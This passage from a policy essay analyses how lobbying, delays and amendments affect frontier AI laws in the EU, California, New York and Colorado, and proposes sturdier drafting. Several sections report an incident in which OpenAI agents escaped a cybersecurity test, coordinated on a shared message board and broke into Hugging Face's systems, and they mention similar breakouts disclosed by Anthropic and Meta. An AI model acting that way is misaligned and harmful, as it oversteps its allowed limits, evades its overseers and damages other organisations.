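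Leaving the computing-power threshold unchanged also changes who has to comply. Developers tend to use more computing power with each generation of models, so more of them cross the threshold over time. But they can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, to build a capable model far below the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar objection to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critics thought its threshold might come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones with worrying abilities. To keep the duties on the same kind of developer, regulators therefore have to revise the threshold from time to time, and each revision gives firms a chance to lobby for a higher one.

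### Drafting the code of practice

Independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice on behalf of the AI Office, with nearly a thousand participants. Model developers also met the experts in separate workshops. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks they could consider. Assessment remained compulsory for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission.

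In February 2025, Google objected to compulsory testing by outsiders. The final code kept such testing for models with systemic risk but allowed exceptions, for instance if the developer cannot find a qualified tester. This was more favorable to developers than the first draft, but it still went further than the Act itself, which does not require outside testers.

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The 2026 revision ended formal approval of codes, so no committee of national officials would vote on a new version. The next round of drafting will therefore probably get even less attention than the first.

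### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

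On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the Office now expects providers to have prepared. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such providers, so he has seen the requests, but he has a commercial reason to stress how demanding they are. The Office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

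The Commission supervises frontier developers directly, which removed one of the arguments for delaying their duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for the AI Act. Such delays helped legislators justify postponing the high-risk duties, but the frontier duties do not depend on national authorities.

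The AI Office has still had trouble keeping up. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

### California and the break-in at Hugging Face

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

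Technology companies had already won substantial concessions before the law passed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to their lobbying. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, listed some of the late changes. The attorney general lost the power to issue regulations, and developers would send assessments of models they use only internally to the state confidentially instead of publishing the assessments. The Department of Technology would recommend changes to legislators each year. Only the legislature can act on those recommendations, so firms have no regulator to persuade, and gaps in the law remain until legislators close them.

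The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board during a cybersecurity test, and 700 of them joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The likely reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener thinks it was a mistake to settle for this narrower law after the veto of SB 1047.

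On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed in 2025. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), no major AI developer had called for changes to the law before. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models that are still in training or evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. Under its proposal, the monitoring would look only for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

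OpenAI's request that California strengthen its AI safety bill supports the idea that firms that have paid to comply with a rule will want it to bind their competitors. OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, so a duty to monitor for such incidents would cost it less than it would cost a firm that had done nothing. It also needed to repair its reputation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which made an industry-wide rule easier to defend. In the same statement, OpenAI supported "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*).

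California's legislative session was almost over by then. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that a separate Californian regime would add to the patchwork of rules. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the break-in did not prompt them, though it may have helped them pass. Neither law changes what counts as a critical safety incident. In November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed getting enough information on serious incidents to the government among the things California needed to do.

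### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Under the state's procedure, the governor can negotiate changes after the vote, sign the original bill and leave legislators to pass the agreed changes separately. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She reached a compromise with the sponsor, Alex Bores, and signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law applies from 1 January 2027.

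Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions:

| | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Developers with the most duties | Spent over $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total on computing | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year |
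| Distilled models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as large-scale harm | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

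The most important provision removed from New York's law was the ban on releasing unsafe models. A developer that judges its own model dangerous must now disclose its assessment but may release the model. The law's fines also fell by a factor of ten. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to $1 million for a first violation in New York, compared with up to €300 million for a breach in the EU.

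Some amendments are stricter and have no equivalent in California's law. Large developers must register, name certain owners and pay fees that fund the regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation.

Cooley also lists independent audits and whistleblower protections among the duties that the amendments removed. MultiState says that legislators had already taken both out before they passed the bill, and quotes Bores explaining that labour law covered most of the whistleblower section. MultiState's account seems likely given this detail, and if it is right, the governor's rewrite was less drastic than Cooley's comparison suggests.

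Hochul had the power that a proposer has in agenda-setting models. Unless legislators could override a veto, they had to choose between her text and no law, so she could get most of what she wanted. After the vote, firms in New York also got some of the terms they had won in California before SB 53 passed, so a company that lobbies successfully in one state may not need to repeat the work in the next.

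It is unclear whether companies persuaded Hochul. In a memo quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". A governor could also reasonably prefer rules that match California's even if no company asked. In October 2025, while the bill awaited her decision, the trade association CCIA, which had also lobbied on the EU's omnibus, published a comparison of the two states' rules, *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). This shows that the industry was following the bill, but letters and meeting records from her office between June and December 2025 would be better evidence of whether it influenced her.

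*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that New York's new office made the hire in September 2026, when Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Registration opened on 10 November. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out, and so does California. Secrecy may encourage firms to report more fully, but it also denies campaigners the best evidence for a stricter rule, which firms and officials will have when they discuss the next regulation.

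### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI used in decisions such as hiring, housing and credit, so it is closer to the EU's high-risk rules than to a frontier law. It is relevant here because legislators postponed and later replaced it.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was due to apply from February 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis put it on the agenda of a special session, which attracted more than 150 lobbyists and four bills, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Consumer groups, educators, unions and businesses reached a compromise, but it collapsed overnight. Kiowa County Press reported that the sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told the Senate the technology industry would rather return to the 2024 law, and that the Business Software Alliance said the deal "fell short". Legislators instead moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

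Business Law Today argued that delaying Colorado's AI Act was not a victory for large technology companies, since the Act remained law. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) correctly predicted that the delay would give the industry another session in which to weaken or repeal the Act.

In April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined on its side. This was the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general then joined both in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, because legislators might replace the Act (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). A magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 1 May legislators introduced a replacement based on the recommendations of a working group that Governor Polis had set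 up the previous autumn (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*). Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old Act would have applied.

Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Firms must instead make disclosures, explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct their data and provide meaningful human review.

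Colorado fits the prediction that duties postponed once are more likely to be weakened later. But lobbyists there had unusual help, because Polis had supported a federal ban on state AI regulation and xAI's lawsuit made the old Act look vulnerable. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the new law removes many of the provisions xAI was challenging. Some rewrite was likely even without the suit, since legislators had been trying to amend the Act for three sessions (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

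### Overriding state laws from Washington

Congress can override a state's duties on frontier AI developers without the state legislature amending them. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Forty state attorneys general opposed the plan, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, and that summer Illinois enacted a frontier AI law based on California's and New York's (KPMG, 2026).

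Pressure from Washington has not stopped states from passing frontier laws, although it may have made them more cautious about what those laws include. New York's law lets a developer use a federal incident report instead of a state one, but only if the state regulator finds the federal standard at least substantially equivalent.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough"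 and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. A company can support a state law and still prefer a national one, since a single set of rules is cheaper to follow and a federal law would also bind developers in states without their own. The duties the federal bill would displace matter more than the company's general attitude to regulation. If Congress set a lower standard than New York's and barred the state from adding to it, the federal law would weaken the RAISE Act even if it were the first national AI safety law.

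### Campaign money and public opinion

Companies seeking different rules from Congress have also tried to influence who is elected to it. Leading the Future, a campaign group, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its early donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

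In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judges that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The groups' results are weak evidence of what their money achieved, because they chose which candidates to back and some would have won or lost anyway. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

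AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. De Bruycker and Colli's climate study found that groups with public opinion on their side were much more likely to succeed. Public opinion should therefore help those defending frontier duties against an open repeal, but it will help them less in a dispute over whether a firm has 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, or over which state laws a federal bill overrides.

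### Why frontier AI differs from chemicals and data protection

Duties on frontier AI developers cover far fewer firms than REACH or the GDPR, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models. By Olson's argument, such a small group should organise easily. But these firms often want different things. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it, and Meta refused to sign the EU code that most of its rivals signed. Such disagreement can weaken an industry's lobbying, as it did when Britain's large banks each defended their own interests after the financial crisis. The chemical industry, by contrast, had largely agreed on what it wanted by the time the Commission shelved the REACH revision.

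The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If they do, a stricter incident rule in New York could change how a Californian company works. The company would then have less to lose if California copied the rule. It would also have more reason to lobby New York's new office, whose regulations would affect the company's operations everywhere.

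Companies and regulators also hire from the same small group of experts, and the companies can usually pay more. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53, one author now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

Frontier AI laws need revision more than most laws do because the technology keeps changing. A chemical's hazards stay the same while regulators study them, but AI developers may release several generations of models before the Commission's first review of the whole AI Act, due by August 2029. Campaigners who oppose every revision of a frontier AI law could end up defending a definition that no longer covers the most dangerous models.

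AI incidents can create support for stricter rules much faster than chemical harms, which usually take years to appear. The GDPR is a closer comparison. Snowden's revelations strengthened Parliament's position while the law was still a draft, so members could amend the text. The Hugging Face break-in came after SB 53 was in force, when the legislature had about six weeks left in its session. OpenAI's request shows that an incident can change what a regulated firm asks for, but it is not yet clear whether legislators will go beyond the firm's proposal.

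One incident is very little evidence. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, the EU has been able to enforce its duties for four, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Of the three, only New York has rewritten frontier duties after legislators passed them, and it did so at the demand of the governor, whose signature the bill needed. California's next session will be a better test, because OpenAI has already said publicly what it wants and its competitors will have to decide whether to support it.

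## Ways to make frontier AI duties last

Duties on frontier AI developers are too new to show which designs last. Political scientists have studied how long other laws, mostly in the United States, go unchanged, and their results offer some guidance for drafting.

### How long laws go unamended

Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center that people believe government programmes are immortal because they see only the survivors. He cited a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, in which American federal programmes had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing fundamentally in each of their first ten years, and about a 1% chance each year after that. At those rates, between a third and two fifths of programmes would end or change fundamentally in their first decade.

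Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, tracked 2,660 laws passed by France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012. Legislators had amended 591 of them by the end of 2012. A law's monthly risk of first being amended was highest in its first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. The AI Act fits this pattern, since its first revision entered into force just under 24 months after the Act itself.

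The falling risk does not show that a duty is fairly safe once it has survived those months, because legislators may simply amend the most vulnerable laws first. Suppose half of all laws have a 10% chance of amendment each year and the other half have a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After ten years legislators have amended most of the vulnerable laws, and the average among the untouched ones is about 3.5%, although no single law has become safer. When Brenner and Fazekas counted repeated amendments as well as first ones, the risk stayed roughly flat over time. Legislators seem to amend some laws again and again, and age alone does not protect those laws.

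Studies disagree about whether a strong majority makes a law last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant American laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. In the European data, laws were more likely to change if the largest governing party had held more seats when they passed, though this pattern came mainly from Italy and the United Kingdom. Brenner and Fazekas also cite Jordan Ragusa's finding that American laws passed under unified government become more vulnerable in the long run.

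Researchers agree more about what happens later. Ragusa and Birkhead collected major repeals by the US Congress from 1877 to 2012 and found that they cluster when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long spell in the minority (LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, 2015). Borghetto and Maeder's *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (2014) studied 158 major EU acts from 1958 to 2003 and found that major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted. A duty's supporters therefore cannot rely on a large original vote to protect it.

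Brenner and Fazekas count amendments that weaken a law the same way as amendments that tighten it, so a low amendment rate does not necessarily mean that protections last.

### Duties in the law, methods in the code

A duty in an EU regulation is harder to loosen than one that exists only in a code of practice, because changing it requires the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The AI Act, for instance, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep current information on the energy used to develop a model. After a member of Parliament complained that the code of practice contains exemptions, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). When she closed it in October, she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives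 on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). She cannot order the Commission to rewrite the code, but the complainant could point to a gap only because the law itself contained the duty.

The argument against putting more detail into the law is that detail goes out of date. It also makes laws longer, and longer laws are amended more often, though the effect is small. In Brenner and Fazekas's data, each additional thousand words goes with a 0.8% higher rate of being amended for the first time. The average EU act grew from about 4,500 words under the Prodi Commission to about 8,600 under the first von der Leyen Commission, according to the Martens Centre (2026), the think tank of the European People's Party. If the same relationship held for EU law, that growth would raise the rate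 by only about 3%. The time it takes to correct a mistake matters more. For example, only the legislature can close the gap in California's SB 53.

The law could reasonably set out who must act and what they must find out, publish and report, while the code covers test methods, which change quickly. The code could add to the legal minimum but not go below it. Officials could still adjust the computing-power threshold through a delegated act, but they would first have to show that the change does not lower overall protection. The AI Act already sets this condition for taking a use off the high-risk list.

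### Fixed dates with a fallback

A fixed application date lets firms plan, but if the standards are late, legislators come under pressure to move the date, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk duties. Tying the date to the standards avoids that pressure but gives firms a reason to slow the standards down, and firms employ many of the people who write them.

Requests to postpone a duty can also get less scrutiny when the duty is about to apply. The European Commission defended its handling of the first omnibus, on company sustainability rules, by arguing that demanding reporting duties were about to apply and that it had to postpone and simplify them immediately (European Ombudsman, *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules*, 2025). But the Commission had known when the duties would apply since legislators adopted them.

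A law with a fallback can keep a fixed date even if the standards are late. The regulator would have to publish a simple specification a year before that date. If it didn't, firms could use any method they documented and explained. The first reports would vary in quality and be hard to compare, and small firms would get less help than a finished standard would give them.

The duties on general-purpose models are the closest test of this idea. The code of practice came out only three weeks before the duties applied, but the duties still started on time, and the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Legislators did not change these duties in 2026. But they apply to a small number of companies, most of them rich, that can cope with short notice better than thousands of makers of hiring tools could.

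### Reviews and expiry dates

A review clause can set out in advance what would justify a change. For a frontier duty, the reviewer might ask whether it still covers the most capable models, which serious incidents it missed, and whether firms spend money on paperwork that nobody uses. The list should require the reviewer to consider tightening the duty as well as loosening it. The Commission identified a possible gap in its first yearly check of the AI Act, which suggests that this can work. The review period should start when the duties apply. The Commission must evaluate parts of the AI Act, including the areas that the high-risk list covers, by August 2028, even though the product duties now begin that same month.

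None of the survival studies tests whether stated criteria make a difference. Such criteria would at least give critics a public list to judge a proposal against. The drawback is another scheduled occasion to reopen the law, which firms will prepare for better than most campaigners can.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) mentions such clauses among the experimental tools that can help regulation keep up with technology. Sunset clauses make a bill easier to pass because doubters know it will expire, and they force legislators to review old rules.

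A sunset clause is a serious drawback for a safety duty because it changes the status quo. In the earlier agenda-setting example, the law stood at 7 and a new Commission that wanted 4 could get only 5, because Parliament preferred the existing law to anything below that. If the law were about to expire, the alternative to a new law would be 1, so Parliament and the pivotal government would both accept the Commission's 4. A Commission that wanted no law could propose nothing and let the existing one expire.

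Legislators could put expiry dates on exemptions and postponements instead of on the duties themselves. A sector that wanted to keep its exemption would then have to argue for it again, and the full duty would return unless legislators renewed the exemption.

### Evidence before an amendment

Brenner and Fazekas found that laws with a published impact assessment had a 32% to 42% lower rate of first amendment than laws without one. The difference was largest where the governing party's ideology or share of seats later changed. Perhaps a law is harder for the next government to dismiss when the case for it is documented. But governments choose which laws to assess and may choose less contentious ones, and Brenner and Fazekas don't claim that the assessments caused the difference. The share of laws with a published assessment also ranged from 2.5% in Hungary to 48% in the United Kingdom. The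 assessments covered the original laws, so the study only indirectly supports requiring one before each amendment.

The European Commission can easily skip steps when it proposes laws. By mid-November 2025, none of that year's omnibus proposals had gone through a proper impact assessment or full public consultation, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). The European Ombudsman's inquiry into urgent proposals covered the first omnibus, two proposals on migrant smuggling and a change to farm policy after protests by farmers. The Commission justified the urgency differently each time. The Ombudsman concluded that, with such a broad interpretation of urgency, the Commission's political leadership could call any situation urgent.

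In the farm case, the Commission proposed the changes on 15 March 2024 and the legislators adopted them on 13 May. The Commission published its supporting analysis more than nine months after the proposal, when the law was already seven months old, so the analysis came too late to inform the debate. The Commission has since promised to publish such analyses within three months, but that deadline would still have fallen after the farm law was adopted.

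The Commission argues in its defence that its Better Regulation rules, which cover assessments and consultations, are not binding law and should be applied proportionately. It has agreed to record the reasons for any exemption, but the ombudsman noted that this promise seems to cover only requests from the Commission's departments. In the cases she examined, the requests came from its political level and a deputy secretary-general. Kergueno and colleagues point out that under the planned rules a single commissioner would decide on exemptions. According to the complainants, nobody else would step in if that commissioner was also in charge of the proposal.

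The environmental law group ClientEarth complains that the Commission's newly published handbook "weakens scrutiny, sidelines independent expertise" and risks favouring large companies (quoted in Penfrat, 2026). The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, supports simpler rules but also wants stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny (*Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026).

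A safety law could require any proposal to postpone or narrow its duties to include an assessment of the effects on safety and an open consultation on the actual text. The ombudsman doubts that a call for evidence is enough, because it comes before the Commission has worked out its options. A later law could override the clause, but legislators would have to do so in public. The requirement would add months to the process and would also slow efforts to tighten the rules after an accident, so it would need an exception for emergency measures that lapse after, say, a year. Assessments can also favour firms, because their costs are easier to count than accidents that did not happen.

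### Disclosure and independent expertise

Published records of meetings seldom show what lobbyists asked for. Officials could publish the papers lobbyists give them, along with each successive draft of the rules. Researchers could then see whether a lobbyist's proposal came before the matching change in the draft, and opponents could reply while the text could still be changed. Some lobbyists would presumably switch to phone calls, and AI developers would have legitimate security details to protect.

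Standards bodies need transparency most, because the register of lobbyists does not cover them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the work of the bodies that draft harmonised AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Lobbying disclosure rules are difficult to pass, even after a scandal. *Investigating the Introduction and the Robustness of Lobbying Laws* (Crepaz, 2017) covers 34 countries from 1995 to 2014. Media attention to corruption led politicians to propose lobbying laws, but these proposals failed to become law. Countries were more likely to adopt such rules if international organisations promoted them or other states already had them. Crepaz calls a law "robust" if it guarantees a high level of transparency and accountability, so the thesis explains why some laws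 are stricter than others, but not how long they last.

Published drafts are useful only to people with the time and skill to read them. Governments could pay campaign groups, universities or small firms' associations to follow a law after adoption, possibly using fees on developers, which will also fund New York's new regulator. There is little evidence that this changes outcomes. European environmental groups had EU funding when they lobbied on the vans law, but Parliament still settled for weaker targets. Governments can also withdraw the money when they dislike the advice.

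### Enforcing early

Parts of a law can disappear while the law itself survives. Scheffler (2024) describes the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Congress or the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most important provisions, some before they took effect and others with very little fuss. For example, Congress twice postponed the law's tax on expensive employer health plans, then repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it.

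Scheffler blames this partly on "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo. A late start date looks like one of these choices, because it makes a cost easier to vote for but gives opponents several years to remove it.

Early enforcement shortens that period, and it gives firms that have paid to comply a reason to want their competitors held to the same rules. The 29 European AI experts whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in mid-2024 broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay relevant will depend more on enforcement than on scope or technical detail. The survey measured opinion, and only two of the 22 first-round respondents came from industry. Still, their view fits the AI Act's revision two years later, which left the duties that already applied almost unchanged.

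Enforcing a rule before the regulator is ready can discredit the rule. One compromise is to start with the duties that need the least preparation, such as publishing documents and reporting incidents, and to add testing requirements later.

### One duty drafted twice

Consider an invented law that requires developers of the most capable models to publish a risk framework. Legislators could draft it in either of these ways:

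| | Fragile draft | Sturdy draft |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Publish a framework that follows the harmonised standard | Publish which severe harms the developer tests for, which results would make it hold back a model, and who decides |
| Start | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029, with fines from 2030 |
| If the standard is late | No provision | Developers use their own method and explain it |
| Models already on the market | Exempt | Must comply within a year |
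| Postponement | The Commission may postpone by delegated act | Needs new legislation, with a safety assessment |

Suppose the standard is behind schedule in spring 2028 and a trade association asks for two more years. Under the fragile draft, the Commission could grant the delay itself. Parliament or the Council could object, but developers would then face fines for failing to follow a standard that does not exist, so even legislators who support the duty would probably let the delay through. Every model released in those two years would never be subject to the duty.

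Under the sturdy draft, the association can make the same request, but the late standard no longer prevents anyone from complying. So the association has to argue that the duty costs too much or does no good, and others can check both claims. If the Commission agrees, it has to submit a proposal to Parliament and the Council and defend it with an assessment.

The sturdy draft also makes requesting a postponement less worthwhile. In the earlier example, postponing a €10 million cost by two years, with a one-in-four chance that the duty would disappear, was worth about €3.6 million to a firm. With a six-month postponement and a 5% chance that the duty would disappear, the same formula gives about €0.9 million. These chances are guesses, and the calculation leaves out what a developer might gain by releasing a model sooner.

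The sturdy draft also has weaknesses. Unless the regulator could reject a developer's framework, the developer could write one so vague that no test result would hold back a model. A determined majority could still repeal the whole duty. And the draft gives opponents more reason to fight the original bill, so a legislature might be able to pass only a duty that is easier to weaken later.

### When a rule should change

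All of these designs make a duty harder to change, which is a serious drawback if the duty is wrong and legislators need to correct it. Legislators who write rules for AI know little about the systems those rules will govern three years later. Ojanen and colleagues call this the pacing problem, and they connect it with David Collingridge's older dilemma that the risks of a technology are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to regulate.

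Some amendments make people safer. The AI omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, but it also banned nudifier systems. California will have to amend SB 53 to close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. A measure that blocked all amendments would have prevented the nudifier ban and would leave the gap in SB 53 open.

There is also a democratic objection to making duties hard to change. Borghetto and Maeder's finding that revisions follow changes in preferences may simply show that elections work as intended. Voters who choose a new majority expect it to be able to change the law, and a legislature that restricts its successors is claiming that its judgment will be better than theirs.

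A legal text that nobody can amend still changes in practice. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, observes that some of the most important American statutes, including the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, have become very hard to amend, and that political polarisation is making this worse. Judges and agencies then have to decide how the old wording applies to new problems. For frontier AI, those decisions would fall to the AI Office, state regulators and courts, and firms would make their arguments there with fewer people watching.

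The best answer to these objections is to protect a rule's purpose and let its text change. The frontier duties exist so that developers look for dangerous abilities before a model can do harm, act on what they find, and let outsiders check. The computing threshold, the list of risks and the hours allowed for an incident report are means to that end. Raising the threshold because ordinary models now cross it serves the purpose if the most capable models remain covered, and lowering it to catch distilled models may serve it better. New York changed the purpose when it dropped its ban on releasing unsafe models, because a developer there can now disclose a danger and release the model anyway.

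The distinction between targeted and major revisions is open to abuse. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to treat amendments as "targeted" if they do not significantly alter a law's policy objectives. For these, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board would only recommend improvements, while it could still issue qualified opinions on major revisions. The ombudsman could not yet tell what else "targeted" would mean in practice. Postponing a law does not change its objectives, so the Commission could call a two-year delay targeted even though nobody would have the law's protection in the meantime.

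Amendments should therefore be judged by how they affect protection, including during any gap they create, and whoever proposes one should have to show that effect. If regulators find after a few years that a required test no longer helps them assess danger, they should be able to show that and drop the test. A trade association that makes the same claim should have to provide the results that support it. People will still disagree about close cases, such as whether a shorter incident report leaves out something important, and legislators will have to settle those by voting.
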